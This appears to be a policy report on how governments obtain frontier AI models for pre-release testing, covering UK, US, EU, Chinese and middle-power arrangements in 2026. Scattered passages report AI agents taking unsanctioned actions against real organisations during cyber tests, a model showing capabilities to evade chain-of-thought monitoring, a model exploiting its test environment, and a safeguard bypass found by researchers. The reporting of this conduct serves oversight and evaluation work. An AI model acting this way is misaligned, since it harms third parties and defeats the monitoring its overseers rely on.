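# Unequal government access to frontier AI models for testing before release

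## What government testing before release is, and how access differs

Several governments test the most capable artificial intelligence models before release, mostly by agreement with the companies that build them. These governments do not all get the same models, the same amount of time or the same freedom to probe. In September 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, tested GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model from the American developer OpenAI, before its public release on 3 September. It could not test Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic, another American developer, had launched two days earlier for a small group of approved partners. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to submit the model in Britain while granting access to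 similar organisations in the United States. Anthropic had not said why. UK AISI had never before missed the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

Both are frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Models do not stay at the frontier for long. In 2026 UK AISI found that two leading models whose files anyone can download performed about as well on cyber tasks as the closed frontier models of four to seven months earlier. Testing a model's capabilities, behaviour and safeguards before its release to customers or the public is usually called pre-deployment evaluation. Because the same model drafts letters, repairs software and answers questions about viruses, testers cannot check it against one intended use and must first choose which harms to look for.

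### What a government tester does with a model

Capability tests measure what a model could do for someone determined to misuse it. In cybersecurity, UK AISI runs "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, and longer simulated attacks with many steps across a network. In biology, the tests usually cover laboratory work. Some of the tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, check whether it can find and fix the errors in an expert's written protocol.

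Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to get past the refusals and filters meant to keep users from those capabilities. The tester acts as an attacker and looks for "jailbreaks", prompts that talk or trick the model into helping. In February 2026, UK AISI published a technique that automates part of this work by generating jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Then there are tests of agents, in which the model works towards a goal over many steps with tools such as a command line or a browser, and the tester watches for things nobody asked it to do. On 28 September 2026 UK AISI reported that Astra, in simulations, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will go on to install.)

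Testing a model's safeguards requires the version customers will get, while testing its capabilities requires safeguards-off access, meaning access to a version without refusals or misuse filters. With safeguards on, a low capability score may only show that the model declined to answer. OpenAI found that Astra refused notably more often than its predecessors on some of the biological tests, and it counted those refusals as successes to get a cautious upper bound on what the model could do. Some reported scores then jumped, and OpenAI attributed most of the increase to safety training rather than new capability.

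Test results also depend on how much effort the tester puts in. OpenAI treats its own results as a lower bound because better prompts, longer runs or further training might bring out more capability. UK AISI has found that raising the cap on the computing power an agent may use changes the capability that a test measures. When a tester finds nothing, that result therefore depends on the time and computing power spent as well as on the model.

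Deep testing carries risks. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in the summer of 2026, explains that the institute tests models with access to the open internet and with some safety filters off. It discloses that during one such cyber evaluation, agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) named the models as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and noted that the institute had identified no resulting harm. A developer that hesitates to give a dozen governments an unprotected model may have commercial motives, but it can also cite the risk of incidents like this one.

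Developers run all these kinds of test themselves, usually with more time and far better knowledge of the model. OpenAI's experts set Astra to attack a widely used browser, with up to 64 subordinate agents and no hints from staff. It produced a working exploit after 29 hours, but the build it attacked turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the official release. Few outside testers could match that test. A government adds a tester with no stake in the launch date and, in some fields, knowledge that a company cannot lawfully hold. *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay carried by the OECD's AI policy site in 2024, noted that some national security evaluations may be open only to government bodies authorized to handle sensitive information.

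Governments also test models after release, and for some models they have little choice. In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart jointly assessed the cyber skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose files are public. Testers need no permission to assess such a model once its files are out. But the findings arrive when people are already using the model, and the developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. Testing before release leaves time to fix a fault or hold the launch, but the tester often sees an unfinished version. UK AISI's alignment tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, for example, used a pre-release snapshot, and later changes to a model can make such results out of date.

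### The testing bodies

The British government set up UK AISI in November 2023, and the institute had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2025). It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to Parliament about the new name.

Its American counterpart began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). It is the main US government body that tests models before release. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Google,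 it is also part of the home government, the government of the country where the developer is based.

The European Union has no exact equivalent. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models and has also taken on the tasks of a safety institute. CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 think-tank survey, described it as the only body in the network with regulatory powers. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, advises on defending networks, so it has an interest in models that can find software flaws by themselves.

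Japan opened an AI Safety Institute in February 2024 within its Information-technology Promotion Agency, with an early focus on how to design and run evaluations. Singapore gave the role to its Digital Trust Centre, which dates from 2022. France's AI evaluation centre brought together two existing bodies, the computer science institute Inria and the national testing laboratory LNE. Canada and South Korea also have institutes. In May 2024, ten countries and the EU announced in Seoul an international network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Most of these bodies belong to it, but membership does not entitle them to model access.

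### Six ways in which access can be unequal

Access means which version of the model a tester gets, when and for how long, and with which safeguards, tools and documents. Governments can differ in whether they get a model, when they get it, how deeply they may test it, how many of a developer's releases they see, whether they may publish or share their findings, and whether they can act on them.

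Most governments do not get access to models before release. In June 2026, a British minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with pre-release access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A developer's limits on who may buy a model do not determine which governments may test it. Ticong, in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, noted that UK AISI was allowed to test Mythos 5 even though the model was restricted to selected US organisations.

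How early a government receives a model affects what it can do with its findings. If it receives the model several weeks before launch, it can report a weakness, wait for the developer to fix it and test again. With only a few days, it can do little more than run the tests it already has. After launch, it can only warn about the weaknesses it finds.

Depth of testing is how thoroughly a government examines one model, including its level of access, the risk areas it covers, the number of runs and the effort it spends drawing out capabilities. The essay on the OECD's site distinguished "black-box" access, where the tester sees only inputs and outputs, from "white-box" access to the model's inner workings. It also distinguished access before the final tuning from access after it. American testers have often had a good deal of access. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements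 With 3 Companies*, reported that developers frequently gave CAISI (now CAISSI) models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that its agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

UK AISI had early access to Astra but could not evaluate it fully. The institute examined whether people could monitor Astra by reading its chain of thought, the written reasoning the model produces before it acts. Astra followed instructions constraining how it reasoned in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for its predecessor. The institute concluded that Astra had capabilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not directly test whether it does so. It could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent, and it cited limited testing time as a reason for the limited depth of its analysis. In long simulated cyberattacks, it also did not receive up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning.

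Frequency of testing is the share of a developer's releases and major updates that a given government tests. The published figures, 30 models for UK AISI and more than 40 evaluations completed by CAISI by May 2026, are counts that can't be converted to shares without the total number of releases and major updates. They also cover different periods and may count different things, since one model can go through several evaluations. Even a government that has tested many models may not get to test the next one. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that by 25 September 2026 Anthropic had declined to submit a model to UK AISI for the second time in a month.

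Governments differ just as much in what they do with the findings. UK AISI publishes many of its results, and the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* adds that findings go to companies, national security partners and international counterparts. But ministers will not always confirm which models the institute has tested. Asked about four developers by name, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government gives no running commentary. In the United States, White House officials told CAISI in June 2026 to stop issuing public assessments, though it continued testing internally, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI had still not resumed publication in November, when ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that its officials had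 recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. For a government with no access of its own, another government's published report may be the only independent evidence, so other governments also lose information when the United States stops publishing.

Finally, governments differ in their power over a release. UK AISI works by voluntary arrangement and cannot stop a launch. The minister responsible defended that system in August 2026 but declined to rule out legislation. The EU AI Office can request information from providers and impose sanctions. The US government has other powers, and in June 2026 it used temporary export restrictions to cut foreign users off from Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

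A government can be strong on some of these six things and weak on others, so ranking governments by "access" would mislead. Britain has had early access to many models but no power over their release. The European Union has had legal power but late access, and in 2024 it might have struggled to use a model even if it had received one early. CFG counted more than 104 days after the AI Office's launch in which the office had neither a head for its AI safety unit nor a chief scientist. The American centre kept its access in 2026 but lost its public voice.

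Unequal testing does not necessarily leave risks undetected, because a developer sells much the same model in many countries, and a flaw that one government finds and the developer fixes is fixed for everyone. But this depends on the government with the best access looking for the dangers that worry the others, and on the developer acting on the findings. Testing may also affect releases, if developers delay a model in a demanding country or launch it first in a lenient one. In 2026, when the testing process had barely begun, people close to American policy expected some effect of this kind. Analysts told the Hindustan Times that companies might change their release plans if they feared that security officials would slow them down, and White House advisers, including the investor David Sacks, warned that overzealous testing could hold back deployment.

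## How governments obtain models to test before release

A government that wants to test an unreleased model has to get it from the company that built it. The United States and Britain ask for the model, and the company may refuse. China requires an assessment before a company offers a generative AI service to the public, though the company carries out much of the assessment itself. The European Union can demand access and fine a company that refuses, but the wording of its law suggests that this power applies to models already on its market.

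### American agreements with developers

The US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, gaining access to their major new models before and after release. According to a news report reposted on longform.social, the institute planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with its British counterpart. Machine Herald's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* (2026) reported that the centre announced three more agreements on 5 May 2026. Besides providing models, Microsoft will also help government scientists probe its systems for unexpected behaviour and build shared datasets and testing procedures, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*.

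No law requires a developer to offer its next model for testing. The developer chooses which model to offer and agrees the dates and level of access with the centre. After testing, the centre gives the developer its findings, and the developer decides what to do about them. ABC News put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. The centre had no permanent leader in November 2026.

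President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies training the largest models to report their own test results to the US government. President Trump repealed the order on the first day of his second term, and the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026) noted that his administration had cancelled the duty to share safety test results. Even under Biden, developers had to provide only reports, and giving the government the model itself was voluntary.

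### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a second voluntary route under the security agencies. Section 3 of *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave them 60 days, until 1 August, to build it.

The process starts with a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that reaches a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Three bodies are jointly responsible for developing the benchmark: the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, is only consulted.

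The NSA's director makes the determination and must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, but does not need their agreement. It is not entirely clear whether "such a determination" means the choice of threshold or the decision about a particular model. Mingyan Liu takes it to mean both in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group. She objects to one official both setting the standard and judging models against it, because no outsider with the right expertise could catch an error.

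Secrecy makes that objection stronger, since a developer cannot rerun a test it has never seen. There is still a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark itself secret, because developers could train their models to pass a published test, and the tasks might show attackers what the NSA considers dangerous. In The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026), Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, said there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but none to hide how the programme works.

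As the order is worded, the label depends only on a model's hacking ability. A model that could help a novice grow a dangerous virus but was mediocre at breaking into networks would not qualify. The government would have to look for that danger through the CAISI agreements, which cover national security risks more broadly.

Once a model qualifies, its developer may give the government access for up to 30 days. A legal commentary on Mondaq noted that an earlier plan had allowed 90. The order sets no minimum, so a developer could offer only a few days and still comply. The access period comes before the developer's planned release to "other trusted partners", organisations that receive the model early so that they can use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. If the developer then spends some weeks on the partner stage, it still has time to fix what the government found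 before releasing the model to the public.

The government must follow requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. But the order does not specify which version of the model a developer should provide or whether the safeguards should be off, and it sets no consequence for a bad test result.

A developer can also refuse without breaking the order. Section 3 ends with a clause saying that it should not be read as authorising a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. But Christopher Koopman, the Abundance Institute's chief executive, argued in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) that the NSA applies the label through a benchmark a company can neither see nor contest, and that the company can choose only whether to hand over access. The NSA would presumably need a developer's help to benchmark a model that nobody outside the company can use,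 but not once the model is on sale.

Some observers doubt that companies could refuse without consequences. The Mondaq commentary suggested that participation could become nearly mandatory, because a company that stayed out would risk national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

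The temporary export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 give these worries some support. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led to the suspension of both models worldwide. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that is suing the government over the order's implementation, says in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) that the bureau had never used its powers this way. The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June. Around the same time, OpenAI agreed to the government's request to limit its forthcoming models to government-vetted partners.

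The directive to Anthropic applied to models already in use, so it did not block a launch, and nothing suggests that the government issued it to punish a refusal to share models. But a company deciding whether to decline a voluntary review will know that the same government can take a model off the market within hours.

### The framework that the White House did not publish

The order left the working details to a framework between government and developers. Officials finished the framework by the deadline but did not publish it. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from unnamed people briefed on White House meetings with industry on 4 August.

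Their accounts, in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), describe a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. That sounds broader than the order's cyber test, but the framework apparently defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk". Officials from several parts of the administration would share the review. During the 30 days, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and employees would have limited access. Nolan takes these to be the developer's own employees. If so, the framework would also restrict a company's internal use of an unreleased model, which most other rules do not.

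The officials asked companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. This makes testers less likely to evaluate an unfinished version, but by then the developer has usually set a launch date and may be reluctant to delay it unless testers find a serious problem.

The framework leaves out open models, whose files anyone can download, and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Nolan pointed out that this excludes the models that worry Washington most, the Chinese releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A voluntary American scheme would have struggled to get those early anyway. Some American companies with open models expect to catch up faster with fewer regulatory obstacles, while others fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. The Daily Signal reported on 5 August that officials were considering extending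 the framework to open models.

The companies at the 4 August meetings, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the arrangement. Smaller and open-source developers were mostly not invited. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the political left and right later asked the White House to publish the text of the arrangement. The organisations argued that secrecy entrenches the largest developers, who know the rules while everyone else has to guess.

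The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. When Axios raised this, an official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Protect Democracy sued for the text on 1 September. The White House had still not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

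On 30 October the government told Protect Democracy that it would release nothing. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a blog's account of the government's letter and index, lists 30 records totalling 60 pages, including a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government claimed, among other reasons for withholding records, that disclosure could cause grave damage to national security. That claim is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. No public version of the framework had appeared by early December.

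The index lists 28 messages, nearly all of them emails, that told AI companies which trusted partners had clearance for early access to a covered model. The first is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework was complete, so the government was clearing partners while it was still writing the rules. The government said the names came from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes, so a developer's existing customers may have an advantage in becoming trusted partners. The people who spoke to Axios said it is unclear whether a foreign government could become one. That may be the most important unknown for allies without testing agreements of their own.

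The White House Accord, which six companies signed in September 2026, mainly concerns the companies' own controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the signatories had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

### United Kingdom

UK AISI's voluntary arrangements date from the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, where leading developers agreed that governments should help test their next models before and after release. The British government has since signed non-binding memoranda of understanding with individual companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. Microsoft has signed an agreement with UK AISI alongside its American one, according to Knowledge Hub Media.

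UK AISI and the developer negotiate the terms of access for each test. The institute has no statutory mandate, so it cannot set a deadline or require a minimum level of access. If it finds a serious weakness, neither the institute nor any minister has the power under AI law to hold back the model's release.

If a developer refuses access before release, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, the institute can usually wait and test the version that customers get. Even that may be impossible when a model goes only to selected partners. Refusing also has few consequences for the developer beyond unwelcome press coverage and a less friendly relationship with a government whose expertise it may want later.

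The system's one real advantage is that a company can show UK AISI an unprotected model, or admit to a weakness it has not yet fixed, without giving evidence to a body that could fine it. A regulator that could impose penalties might get more models, but companies might be less candid with it. That would help explain why UK AISI has tested so many models without any legal power, though the British government has no legal way to obtain a model when a developer changes its mind.

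### European Union

The European Commission has had enforceable powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and it exercises them through the EU AI Office. The AI Act lets it first request documents (Article 91), then test the model (Article 92), then request corrections (Article 93).

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may ask a provider for the technical documentation that the Act requires it to keep, and for any other information needed to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Act's scientific panel of independent experts can prompt a request when it needs information for its work.

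Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model after consulting the European AI Board, on which the member states sit. It may do so when the information it gathered under Article 91 is not enough to assess compliance, or when it wants to investigate systemic risk, especially after a warning from the scientific panel. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, and the Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can demand access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and it can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. The text does not mention access to a model with its safeguards off, but "further appropriate technical means" looks broad enough to include it.

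Under Article 93, the Commission may then ask the provider to comply with its duties or, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, to reduce that risk. It may also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that withholds information, denies access or ignores a requested measure faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

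Article 92 does not specify timing, so whether it covers a model not yet on the EU market depends on other parts of the Act. Article 2 applies the Act to providers that place general-purpose models on the Union market, and it excludes research, testing and development before that point. Article 3's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. "Placing on the market" means first making the model available in the Union. The remedies are also consistent with Article 92 not covering models before that point, since a company can withdraw or recall only a product it has already supplied.

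The AI Office therefore probably cannot use Article 92 to demand a model that a developer is still preparing for release or sells only in the United States.

A provider may, however, have to notify the Commission about a model before releasing it. Notice is due within two weeks of the model meeting the computing threshold, or of the provider learning that it will, and that can happen during training. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also treat a model's life as starting with its main training run and count the provider's later development of it as part of the same model. The AI Office could therefore argue that its powers cover an unreleased update to a model already sold in Europe. This argument is much weaker for a wholly new model. The powers are so recent that the courts have had little chance to settle the question.

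The office has two weaker ways to learn about a model early, but neither gives it a model to test. It may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider under the Act, and many developers have signed a code of practice that calls for a safety report by around the time of release.

The Commission sent its first information requests in August 2026, within weeks of gaining the power to enforce them. Some accounts give the date as 24 August and others as 29 August. These requests produce documents, so the AI Office would have to go on to use Article 92 to examine a model itself.

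### China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, are binding and apply to services offered to the public. A provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators interpret this condition broadly, so it covers most chatbots open to the public. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also oversees online content.

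The provider does the first round of testing itself or hires someone to do it. Technical requirements issued in 2024 list 31 risks, among them content that threatens state power, discrimination and the infringement of other people's rights. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. It submits the results and supporting documents to the administration's local office, which reviews them and passes the case to the national level. Officials can also try the service themselves.

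In practice, regulators treat completion of the generative AI filing as a condition for opening a service to the public, so they can delay a launch by declining to complete it. The written rules set a separate deadline for the algorithm filing, which is due within ten working days of launch. After launch, a provider under inspection must explain its training data, labelling rules and algorithms and give technical help. If it breaks the rules, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend the service.

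The Chinese route is therefore the strictest of the four, but its coverage is limited. The measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover internal use or models sold only abroad. The tests also concentrate on what a service will say, so a chatbot could pass them while having cyber or biological capabilities that UK AISI would want to examine closely. And because the leading American developers do not offer their models to the Chinese public, the filing rule does not give the Chinese government access to those models before release.

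### Countries without a frontier developer

Most governments have neither a large AI company to negotiate with nor a market as big as the EU's. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined the rules of twenty middle powers, counting the EU as one. They define a middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has some influence over how people use the models, through its market, its regional weight or its rule-making. France and Canada are borderline cases because they host Mistral and Cohere, which train general-purpose models but fall short of the frontier on estimates of training compute.

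The researchers worked from primary legal texts, including laws, official guidance, national strategies and draft bills, and recorded each provision separately. They looked for rules in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating and verifying models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded when they could confirm that a jurisdiction had no rule. Experts on individual jurisdictions helped check the results, which cover the period up to 30 July 2026. The study is a working paper, and its authors are still revising the dataset.

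Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction that imposed a binding evaluation duty on model developers. Almost none of the bodies that governments had set up to evaluate models had the power to act on their findings. Binding duties usually fell on companies using or selling AI applications, often through regulators whose mandates predate general-purpose AI.

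Like Britain, those governments can only ask for an unreleased model, but most have less to offer in return. Some are trying to change this. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the sample's most demanding duties on providers, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members. But these duties would have to bind companies based abroad, which these countries can neither license nor tax.

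Anton Leicht, a critic of middle-power regulation, thinks that middle powers' laws were never likely to constrain frontier developers and that these countries should focus on how people deploy AI within their borders. The lack of binding evaluation duties is consistent with his view, but it leaves open whether a group of middle powers could get more access by asking together.

### The routes compared

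| Route | Voluntary or binding | Before or after release | Power to block a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| US testing agreements | Voluntary | Both | None |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Access is voluntary; the NSA's label is not | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | None under the order; in June 2026 the government used export controls against models already in use |
| UK AISI arrangements | Voluntary | Both | None |
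| EU AI Act, Articles 91 to 93 | Binding, with fines | After the model reaches the EU market, on the better reading | No approval stage; the Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
| China's assessment and filing | Binding for services to the public in mainland China | Before launch, with inspections afterwards | Yes, for those services |
| Other middle powers in the mapping | No binding evaluation duty on developers | Before release only if the developer agrees | Almost no evaluation body can act on its findings |

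## Which governments tested the main models of 2026, and why

For each of the strongest American models in 2026, the developer and the American government decided which governments could test it. Britain and the European Union had to negotiate with one or both of them, and Britain got far more access.

Most of the bargaining concerned Anthropic's Mythos models, which are exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Press reports sometimes confuse one Mythos model with another. IT Pro, for instance, dates the launch of Mythos 5 to April, when Anthropic had released only its predecessor, Mythos Preview. From version 5 onwards, Anthropic also offers the general public the same underlying model as each Mythos, with stricter safeguards, under the name Fable.

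| Model | Release in 2026 | UK AISI | EU bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April, to selected partners | Tested it | Meetings with Anthropic, but no access by May |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June, to selected partners | Tested it before release | ENISA was testing it by 10 September |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, to US organisations | Did not get it before release | No access as of 10 September |
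| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Tested it before release | ENISA was testing it by 11 September |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November, to vetted organisations | Tested it before release | No reported access |

The US government had testing agreements with both developers throughout. Its tests are harder to trace because CAISI (now CAISSI) stopped publishing assessments in June.

### April and May: Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5-Cyber

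Anthropic said that Mythos Preview could find and exploit vulnerabilities "in every major operating system and every major web browser". In April it therefore gave the model only to a handful of large technology and Wall Street companies, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). Through a programme called Project Glasswing, these companies used the model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers had a comparable one.

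UK AISI also tested Mythos Preview, but the European Commission did not. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic by May. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, called these good exchanges but avoided a journalist's question about whether the Commission had requested the model. It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic turned down a request or never received one.

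OpenAI, by contrast, offered the Commission its new model GPT-5.5-Cyber without being asked. The Commission had not yet decided who would receive it, but Regnier named ENISA, the AI Office and the Commission's digital department, DG Connect, as candidates. When asked how these bodies would keep the model out of the wrong hands, he promised only that the Commission would take the necessary precautions. There is no public confirmation that anyone in Brussels later tested GPT-5.5-Cyber.

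Until this point the developers seem to have made the decisions, and Anthropic was becoming more open to foreign users. In late May, after lobbying from the EU, it proposed giving ENISA access to Mythos. The proposal began months of argument over the type and scope of access, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard, *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). On 29 May Anthropic said it would work with the US and allied governments to expand Glasswing. Before launching Mythos 5, it extended the programme to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries, according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

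### June: the export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic released Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners and Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. UK AISI had access to both before release. At 5:21 pm Washington time that Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order to cut off access for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

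The order was an "is-informed letter", which the Commerce Department uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for exports that would not otherwise require one. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed the letter. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in it. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

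The reason given in the letter matches the second ground. According to Reuters, which obtained the letter, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models (cited in Kim, 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*). Anthropic complained that day that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Both accounts can be true if Lutnick named the danger without describing the evidence for it.

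That evidence was apparently a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With their method, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it repeated the exploit demonstration with eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and that all eight could produce it. It concluded that the method had exposed no capability unique to Mythos. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it also reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

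Mayer Brown's lawyers considered the order unprecedented in several ways. Lutnick used a rule about particular countries to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. He also treated remote use of a model as an export, although the department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software did not count as an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department the power he assumed it already had. An American customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

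The order's breadth mattered more to foreign testers than its legal novelty. According to Mayer Brown, the licence requirement applied to any foreign person regardless of country, so a British government scientist would be treated the same as a customer in Moscow. UK AISI's understanding with Anthropic could not exempt UK AISI from such an order.

The department relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff. DW reported that more than 100 companies and institutions would get the model back. Anthropic described them as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fortune (2026) noted that Lutnick did not mention any change for Fable 5 in his letter. According to Hiru News, the government's request that OpenAI limit its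 next model, GPT-5.6, became public the same day.

On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Baran (2026) reported in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that his letter based the decision on Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use and work with the government on how it releases "current and future models". The department reserved the right to reinstate the requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic also publicly promised its American government partners expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, with staff and computing power to help them test. It made no matching offer to allied governments in that announcement.

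From 1 July anyone could use Fable 5 again, but most foreign organisations still could not get Mythos 5. Although the licence requirement had ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for Glasswing's international partners. UK AISI was an exception and must have regained access within weeks, because Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model attacked a real software project during a British cyber evaluation in July.

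### September: Mythos 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and the White House request

When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, it announced that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". UK AISI did not get it. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote about this to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. Kelly quotes him as writing that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". On that account, Anthropic excluded all foreign organisations, not just the British institute. An external partner, presumably American, did test the model. According to Anthropic's safety document, the partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its test environment.

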